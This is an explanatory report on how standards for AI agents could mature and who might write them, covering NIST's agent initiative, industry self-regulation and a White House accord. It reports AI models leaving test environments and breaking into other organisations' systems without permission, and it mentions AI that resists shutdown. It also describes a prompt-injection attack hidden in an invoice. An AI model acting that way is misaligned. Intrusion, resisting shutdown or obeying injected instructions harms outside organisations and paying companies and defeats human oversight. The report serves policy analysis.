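# Standards for AI agents: what a mature standard would require and who should write it

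## What an agent standard is and what would make it mature

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme on standards for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says that agents can now work alone for hours, debug code, manage email and shop for goods. A standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or terms for repeated use. Older products such as radio transmitters have a settled system of standards, certifiers and market checks. Agents have much less, and in December 2026 most of the documents that address them are drafts, voluntary guidance or policies that AI companies wrote for themselves.

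### An agent that pays an invoice

Suppose a company tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent searches the company's mail, finds the invoice and notes the amount and the bank account. It then checks the purchasing database to see whether the company ordered and received the goods. If the records match, it instructs the bank to pay and checks that the payment went through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes this pattern as a loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. A harness is the software that runs the loop and carries out the model's requests to its tools.

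According to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, an agent keeps its state from one interaction to the next, plans several steps ahead, calls outside tools and acts without approval at each step. This distinguishes it from a chatbot, which could draft a reply to the supplier but not pay, and from a conventional payment script, which could pay only by following steps that a programmer had set beforehand.

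Rules written for ordinary software fit agents poorly, partly because agents take many steps to finish a task. If an agent making a payment misreads one digit of the account number at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still send the money to a stranger. Small error rates also add up. If each of twenty steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the agent will complete all twenty without an error only about 82% of the time.

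An agent's access to tools matters as much as its model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, defines an agent's "action space" as the set of actions it can take in the world. The agent's tools determine that set. The invoice agent can at worst misreport a bill if it only has permission to read mail, but the same model can empty an account if it has a payment tool. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a test of the model alone.

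How independently the agent acts is a separate matter that depends on how the operator configures it. One company may let it make payments under €500 on its own but require approval for larger ones, while another may let it make all payments without approval. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how engineers write software requirements, identifies this boundary, which covers what the agent may do and under how much oversight, as what current practice leaves out.

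The agent's behaviour also varies, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The agent might query an odd invoice on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. The operator also cannot count on the agent to recognise its limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, and judged that they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

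Finally, the agent may delegate the check on the bank details to a second agent, while the supplier's own agent answers its queries. Egan and Withers observe in *Agent Security RFI*, a submission to NIST from the think tank CNAS, that agents used to finish quickly with people meaningfully involved, but that long unsupervised runs and sprawling exchanges between agents are increasingly common. A rule that obliges "the operator" to approve payments is hard to apply when agents from three firms helped make the payment.

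### Unsettled terms, and why US documents say "super intelligence"

The terms used to describe agents are inconsistent. *AI Agents*, a draft that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released for review in 2026, attributes inconsistent governance and security gaps to the lack of shared terms. Scales of autonomy, for example, differ between papers. *ASTELD* uses five levels, ranging from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to operation with no human oversight. *Agents of Chaos* uses six, and an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise its own limits and hand over to a person. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of "level 3" without knowing which scale the vendor is using.

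People also confuse autonomy with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, separates how far an agent acts without its user from how well it performs on tests, but reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark may show that the invoice agent is good at bookkeeping, but not how often anyone checks its work.

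A further complication in the United States is that federal agencies have been told to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives the reason that the old name undersells the technology. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order instead defines SI as whatever falls under the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This includes invoice agents and simple sales forecasting systems.

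The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order changes the language of official communications and leaves statutes, existing regulations and contracts unchanged, though it also asked a presidential adviser to propose a legal definition within 60 days. As a result, both terms are in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its remit covers "commercial SI systems". NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The term "SI" in a federal document therefore does not indicate how capable a system is.

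### Five kinds of document

People use "standard" for documents that prove very different things. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for NIST, quotes the strict definition from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. That definition requires consensus and approval by a recognised body, so a company's internal policy would not qualify. A looser definition covers any published document that sets requirements, methods or terms for repeated use, and five kinds of standard in this sense are relevant to agents.

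A technical specification states what a product must do or how it must be built. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible, because design standards can block better designs. For the invoice agent, a performance requirement might forbid any payment without a matching order, and a design requirement might fix the format in which the agent sends its instruction to the bank. Following a specification proves that the product has the listed features, but an agent can still send a correctly formatted instruction to pay the wrong firm.

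A test method specifies how to measure an agent's performance, including which invoices the tester feeds to the agent, how many times, and what counts as an error. Following it proves that the tester measured the error rate in the stated way, so a buyer can compare it with the rates for other agents. Someone else decides whether a 2% error rate is good enough.

Management-system standards apply to the organisation. Two of the most widely used are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. An auditor checks whether the company has the required policies and procedures and follows them. Compliance shows that the vendor is well organised, which gives some reason to trust its products, but it does not measure the products themselves.

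Guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, offers advice. A company that follows the framework has considered the risks its drafters thought important. But because such guidance has no pass mark, two companies can both follow it and have very different safeguards.

A safety framework sets out which risks an AI company tests for, what safeguards it applies and when it stops. A company that follows its framework proves only that it kept commitments it chose itself and can usually change.

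### From the standard to the certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard, which the standard itself does not show. Carnahan and Phelps divide it into stages. First, somebody gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Somebody then decides whether the evidence is sufficient and issues a statement, which is called a declaration of conformity if it comes from the product's supplier and a certification if it comes from an independent body. Surveillance may follow, in which assessors repeat some of the checks to see whether the statement still holds. For example, the US communications regulator requires the certifiers of radio transmitters to sample products from suppliers or the market after approval and to report on them every year.

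Self-declaration is appropriate in some cases. *Standard vs certificate*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, notes that a company can often declare for itself that it meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps say this is usually suitable when a failure would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist, or when somebody can take the faulty product off the market. An agent that sorts mail might meet the first condition. An agent that moves money would have to rely on the other two, and a bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse.

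In accreditation, an accreditation body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO issues no certificates and does not treat accreditation as compulsory. An unaccredited certifier may be sound, but the buyer has to verify that without an accreditation body's help. Accreditation bodies are the last level of checking, so they declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them and review one another.

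All of this can remain voluntary unless a law, a contract or a membership organisation makes it binding. US law, for example, lets the workplace-safety regulator require certain equipment to meet safety requirements, and the regulator recognises private laboratories to test it. A company buying the invoice agent could make a certificate a condition of purchase. An organisation can require its members to comply and discipline or expel those who don't. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which leading US technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, appears not to be binding in any of these ways. The president called it "morally binding", but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

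### Six marks of maturity

No official body has defined when an agent standard is mature. The six criteria below were compiled for this report, mostly from what conformity assessment needs to work.

- Shared terms. If buyer and vendor mean different things by "approval", they cannot agree on whether the agent waited for it.
- Testable requirements. An assessor who has to check that an agent is "appropriately safe" can only offer an opinion.
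- Repeatable tests. When two laboratories get different results from the same agent, the buyer learns more about the laboratories than about the agent.
- Independent assessors. A vendor that marks its own work has a reason to pass it.
- Consequences for failure. A company that loses neither money, customers nor its certificate can ignore a bad result.
- Revision from incident data. Agents will fail in ways that the drafters did not foresee, and assessors will go on approving the same fault until somebody writes it into the tests.

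A buyer can apply these six marks to the invoice agent. Suppose the vendor shows the buyer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an accredited certifier. The buyer can look it up in a public database and conclude that a competent outsider has examined how the vendor manages information security, within the scope printed on the certificate, and returns periodically to check again. For information security, the certificate does well on most of the six marks.

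The buyer can conclude almost nothing about the payments. The auditor did not have to watch the agent match an invoice to an order, count how often it got the account number right, or check whether it stops when a person tells it to. Carnahan and Phelps warn that a standard covering the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence in the pot. Similarly, this audit had to cover the vendor's data security but not the agent's decision to pay.

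A certificate for the agent itself would be more useful, but the buyer would still need to know what the assessor had tested. The result applies only to the tested model, with the same tools and the same limit on unapproved payments. If the vendor switches to a newer model, or the buyer raises the limit from €500 to €50,000, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. A certificate also doesn't establish who must repay the money when a payment goes wrong, unless a contract or law adds that.

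### What a standard has to cover, and who might write it

The gaps in the invoice case concern human oversight, reliability and accountability. Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, approve, interrupt or reverse what the agent does. Reliability is how consistently the agent does the intended task over repeated runs and in changed conditions. Whether anyone can certify reliability is disputed. Accountability is the ability to trace a payment to a responsible person or organisation and make them answer for it.

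Five groups could plausibly write the rules. AI companies could do it through their own industry body, since they know the models best and could revise the rules quickly. Government technical agencies such as NIST have testing staff and no product to sell, but what they publish is mostly voluntary. Legislators can make rules binding, and could set duties in law while formal standards bodies such as ISO or Europe's CEN-CENELEC work out the detail, as happens with the EU's harmonised standards. The engineers who build the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another could put some of the rules directly into the software. Auditors and insurers could refuse to certify or insure companies that don't meet their requirements, and insurers would have a financial reason to be strict because lax requirements would leave them paying more claims.

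## A standards body run by the AI companies

AI companies already write many of the rules that govern their models. Several have published safety frameworks since 2023, and by September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body to set common standards for testing, incident reporting and audits. Nobody had reported its launch by early December 2026. Supporters say the companies have the resources and can move quickly. Critics object that the companies would be writing their own rules and might use them to disadvantage smaller rivals.

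### The companies' own safety frameworks

A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The company tests a new model for these abilities and promises stronger safeguards if the model exceeds a threshold. The safeguards include information security, limits on deployment, and accountability practices, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere.

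The frameworks of the three companies behind the new body differ on agents. *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains* reports that Google's 2025 version covers AI systems that could resist being shut down. Under its policy that year, Anthropic asked whether a model could do the work of one of the company's junior researchers. Under its own framework, OpenAI tracked whether a model could speed up AI research, and listed long-range autonomy among the risks it was still studying.

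All three companies wrote these documents to address severe harm. An agent that pays the wrong supplier would not reach any of their thresholds, however often it made the mistake. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily compare results across companies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds both similarities and differences. A shared body could at least hold the companies to the same thresholds and tests.

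### Why the companies might be the right authors

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that funding for a testing body "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". He writes that the body has to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale computing. The developer is also the only one who has the model before release and can see how it behaved during training.

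The argument about speed is at least as strong. Hassabis wants to revise the tests about every three months at first and to drop any benchmark that has become too easy. If Congress wrote a particular test into a statute, it would have to vote again each time the test went out of date, whereas an industry body could replace the test at a meeting.

Companies also have a commercial reason to take part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that wants banks to let its agents move money needs the banks to believe the agents are safe.

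Even ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group that wants binding rules, agrees that the leading AI companies have the deep technical expertise and that it should inform federal rules. That is a reason to consult the companies, and perhaps to make them pay, but it doesn't show that they should have the final word on what counts as a pass.

The companies also lack some of what testing requires. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed federal capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone build such a weapon, a tester may need information that the government keeps secret. Hassabis would also have federal agencies and the US national laboratories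 help with tests that bear on national security. These capabilities matter little for testing an agent that pays invoices. For ordinary commercial failures, the companies' claim to superior knowledge is less clear, because the bank and the purchasing department know more than the model's developer about what a correct payment looks like.

### Hassabis's plan of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis published his plan for the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He hoped to launch the body by the end of the year and had discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival companies, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards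 body* (Deutscher, 2026).

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. A model that scored above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab", wherever the developer was based and whether or not it released the model openly. The lab would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would examine the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and the lab would work with the body on any critical weakness found after release.

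Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, secure their systems and pay for safety research. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs.

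Hassabis proposes some tests specifically for agents. Testers could look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception, and check that a model writes its reasoning in a form people can read. The labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that developers could not tune a model to the questions.

A pass would cover the model but not an invoice agent built on it. The vendor adds the payment tool and sets the approval limit after the developer has released the model, and Hassabis does not propose another review at that point. He also exempts models below the threshold. A vendor could therefore build an agent on a cheaper, less capable model, give it access to a bank account and never deal with the standards body.

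### From the plan to the reported authority

The plan quickly won support from rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei already agreed on much of the substance. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a US-led body that could certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. By then the Trump administration had intervened twice over particular models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, and officials privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

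For a time, the government seemed likely to supervise the body. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would also oversee the AI body. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account, attributes the failure to public opposition from Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

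In early August, the administration and the leading AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary framework, which the government annoyed smaller AI companies by keeping private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. That week, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). That summer, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test.

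On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Amodei had just called for slower AI development, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. The same week, a researcher who had left Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Huang called such warnings irresponsible.

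Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the companies may have changed them since.

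According to 李, the planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The certification would amount to accreditation for AI auditors, which buyers of agents badly need, and standards writers could learn from incident reports that follow common rules.

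The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, already did some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted to add to CAISI's testing, but the group had not agreed how to divide the work. The group also had not settled the membership rules. It did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, although the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

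The group was considering several people for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on technology; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on technology. It was also considering Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. METR evaluates models for AI companies, so the authority would have to keep Barnes out of METR's certification.

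Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already founded one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* describes its aims as supporting safety research, identifying best practices and helping with standardised evaluations. The new authority would go further by taking a direct part in testing or in certifying testers. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public worry. OpenAI is also backing another route, the Appia Foundation, which it helped to found under the Linux Foundation. The foundation will turn international standards into specifications that assessors can use, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

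### How FINRA works, and how much of it the AI version would have

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, defines FINRA as an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation under SEC supervision. The funding makes FINRA easy to mistake for a trade association, but a self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and disciplines them. FINRA can do this effectively because federal law backs it.

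US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which generally invites public comment and can reject them. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and can demand their records. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because the firm loses the right to deal with the public. A firm that resigns to escape a fine loses that right too.

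The AI proposals borrow some of these features:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary at first; frontier models would later have to pass a review | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight | No government oversight |
| Checks | FINRA examiners inspect firms | The body tests models up to 30 days before release | Certified outside auditors; the authority's own testing role is undecided |
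| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US deployment without a pass, once the review is compulsory | None announced |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not reported |

The authority's lack of penalties matters most. Stan reports that the companies based the plan on FINRA but had not set out any enforcement powers. FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it, whatever the broker's customers think. If OpenAI disliked an auditor's findings, it could presumably leave the authority and keep selling the same agent. Membership might still be worth something if large customers refused to buy from non-members, and the authority could publish the names of companies that failed audits, but both pressures depend on what other people choose to do.

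Congress could change this by making membership compulsory, but the administration would find it hard to do so alone. Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, though the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures brokers. Both agencies' powers concern financial markets. Selling an agent that pays invoices does not make an AI company a broker, so a body with FINRA's full powers would probably need a new statute.

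### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has one page of text and one page of signatures.

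According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
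- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to see that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The arrangement would give a worried engineer somebody outside the product team to tell, and directors could not easily claim that nobody had warned them. But the auditor would be assessing controls that the company had designed. Financial auditors compare a company's books with published accounting rules. AI has no equivalent rules yet, so two companies with very different safeguards could both receive a good report.

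The passage about hacking is the most relevant to agents. It followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. In principle, an auditor could test this requirement by giving an agent a way out of its test environment and recording whether the agent takes it. The auditor would need to decide how many attempts to observe and what counts as an "unintended" way into a system.

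The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and left open the possibility of putting the measures into law later. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", as Basu reports. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered.

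The following weekend, the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new AI czar, leads the administration's work on this. The task force has said it will let the industry lead on safety, while the task force studies how adversaries misuse AI and helps shape safety standards.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to give the six signatories tacit approval for a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that the task force will offer the organisation voluntary guidance, watch for any harm to US competitiveness with China, and consider whether the government needs firmer powers over it. Clayton knows the model well from overseeing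 FINRA as chair of the SEC. Even if Nguyen is right, tacit approval would not give an AI body FINRA's legal powers.

### Who would be inside the room

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere has published its own safety policy. He wrote on 13 September that his dispute is over who should draft the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules serve. A large company can absorb the cost of a month's review and a team of auditors more easily than a small one can. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also choose the benchmarks, they could favour ones that suit their own models, even without meaning to.

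Hassabis's plan answers some of this by giving open-source developers seats on the board and exempting start-ups whose models fall below the threshold. The Standards Authority is harder to defend on this point, because three companies have been choosing its functions and possible leaders before any others have joined. Companies that join later would have to accept those choices or try to change them from a minority position.

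Gomez's charge also raises a question of antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. They may generally set standards together, but not to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt from antitrust liability a steel conduit maker that had packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. A joint safety test would probably be easy to justify, but a coordinated slowdown would be riskier because rivals would be agreeing to hold back new products. Courts have given securities self-regulators some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. An AI body without government oversight could not count on the same treatment, so by going ahead alone, the companies may have made a slowdown, the boldest part of Hassabis's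 plan, the hardest part to carry out.

If Meta declined to join a voluntary standards body, the body would lack one of the largest AI developers in the country, and its members would bear costs that Meta avoided. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the body. He signed the accord about two weeks later. The two are compatible because the accord lets Meta control its own safeguards and choose how to meet its commitments, whereas a standards body could impose a common test.

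Other critics reject self-policing more generally. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. ARI wants government to have the final say over standards and to make them mandatory, arguing that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". The group also alleges that developers have backed away from earlier safety commitments. The three companies can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. That is a good reason to start without the government, but a weaker reason to design a body that could go on without it indefinitely.

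The Council on Foreign Relations article takes the middle position that self-regulation can work if the companies don't control it alone. Nguyen expects that companies left to themselves would mainly measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He therefore proposes that a national laboratory or similar research centre help decide what the body measures, and that civil society groups nominate an organisation to put forward the harms they consider worst.

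FINRA has thousands of member firms and a board with public-interest directors, so a few large firms cannot easily take it over. An AI body with six members would lack that protection. Nguyen would let it start with six but would also add a second class of members, including banks and health-care companies that deploy AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the body rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer appointed by the task force. He wants the body to give allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute a forum, and to agree with the task force on how companies report major security incidents.

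Including deployers would matter especially for agent standards. A bank that has seen an agent misread account numbers has evidence that a model developer may never see, and it bears some of the loss. But under Nguyen's proposal, the bank would only advise, and the six developers could outvote or ignore it.

If the overseer came from the White House task force, the administration could also favour a company it liked or punish one it didn't, and the companies would have reason to avoid offending it. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis has argued for an independent board rather than a regulator under White House control. Such a board could also be independent of the companies if they did not appoint its members or set its annual budget. Hassabis's plan reserves places for independent experts but does not specify who would appoint them.

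## Voluntary guidance from government agencies

A government technical agency already has some of the independence that an industry body would have to build. NIST, for example, does not sell agents, and Congress sets its budget. But it has little power over AI companies, which may ignore its advice. Singapore has also issued voluntary guidance, in a framework written specifically for agents. Supporters think voluntary guidance suits a technology that nobody yet understands well. Critics question how useful it is to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a company's bank account.

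### The case for advice without force

A government agency with no product to sell has no reason to prefer a test that one company's agent passes. It therefore avoids the suspicion of bias that comes with benchmarks chosen by the three companies behind the Standards Authority.

An agency can also bring competing companies together with their customers and critics. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. At such a meeting, a bank can describe what went wrong with an agent without having to join a developers' industry group. Companies have less reason to hide failures from NIST than from a regulator because NIST cannot fine them, but a regulator may still learn of anything they admit in public.

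Like an industry body, an agency can revise its advice without waiting for a vote in the legislature or a ballot of national standards bodies. Its mistakes also do less harm, because companies can stop following bad advice. Suppose an agency recommended human approval for every payment, and companies then found that clerks with 500 requests a day approved them all without reading them. The companies could drop the practice immediately, whereas if a statute required it, they would have to keep collecting worthless approvals until the legislature acted.

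The last advantage is measurement, which has been NIST's main work for more than a century. In July 2026 the agency announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In an older project, NIST researchers tested deepfake generators against deepfake detectors, which showed how well both performed and improved the researchers' measurements. Few companies would pay for such work alone, since their competitors could use a published method for free. Once the method exists, an insurer and a bank can both use it even if they disagree about how many errors are acceptable.

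### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its programme for agents on 17 February 2026, through its AI centre and its Information Technology Laboratory. The agency said it would help industry write the standards, but did not promise to write them itself. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the three lines of work, which the agency calls pillars, for providing this help.

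Under the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings and does gap analyses, which compare existing standards with what agents need. It then writes voluntary guidelines for the industry groups that draft standards. It also works to keep the United States a leader on agents at international standards bodies.

The second pillar covers the open protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to one another. NIST identifies what prevents agents from different developers from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects.

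The third pillar is research. NIST studies how an agent can prove its identity and its authority to act. The blog posts *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discuss this subject. NIST also develops security evaluations, partly so that consumers can compare products. These evaluations would help the buyer of an invoice agent more than anything else in the programme.

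NIST's AI centre had already issued a request for information on agent security in January, with replies due by 9 March. The centre asked which threats are unique to agents, how developers defend against them, how to measure whether the defences work, and how operators can restrict and monitor the systems in which agents act. One such threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a fraudulent invoice might contain white text, invisible to a person, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent might act on it. The CNAS paper on long unsupervised runs was one of the replies.

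The listening sessions, planned to begin in April, dealt with particular sectors. NIST wanted to learn what stops organisations from adopting AI, especially agents, and then start projects to remove those obstacles. By May the centre was working on a community engagement tool for health care, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). Asking about barriers to adoption can reveal some potential harms, as when a hospital holds back because it fears that an agent will leak patient records. But it can miss the harm that an agent's mistakes do to people outside a company that is happy using it.

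### What NIST had published by December 2026

In February, NIST promised to announce research, guidelines and other products "in the months ahead". Ten months later it had finished few documents about agents, and some of those came from parts of the agency outside the AI centre.

The most substantial guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's AI centre wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. NIST's report on the May workshop records what participants said about gaps in preparation and about who should do what after an incident.

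Two more documents are drafts. On 9 November the agency released a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Hamin's four co-authors come from NIST, a university, an AI company and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), this edition concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It also has a glossary, and the agency intends the document to give later standards a common language. That would help establish shared terms, the first mark of maturity, at least for security.

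The second draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November, and the agency is taking comments until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Measuring it would be useful for judging whether a model helps amateurs build weapons, but less so for judging an agent that works alone.

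The rest is still a plan. After the May workshop, NIST's list of future work included an update to its guide on responding to cyber incidents, possible new resources for model developers, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. None of the finished documents or drafts gives the buyer of an invoice agent a test with a pass mark.

Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's policy work on AI standards, acknowledged the delay in May, saying that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, which most organisations still use. Although an agency can change its advice within a week, it can't publish a good test until someone has developed one.

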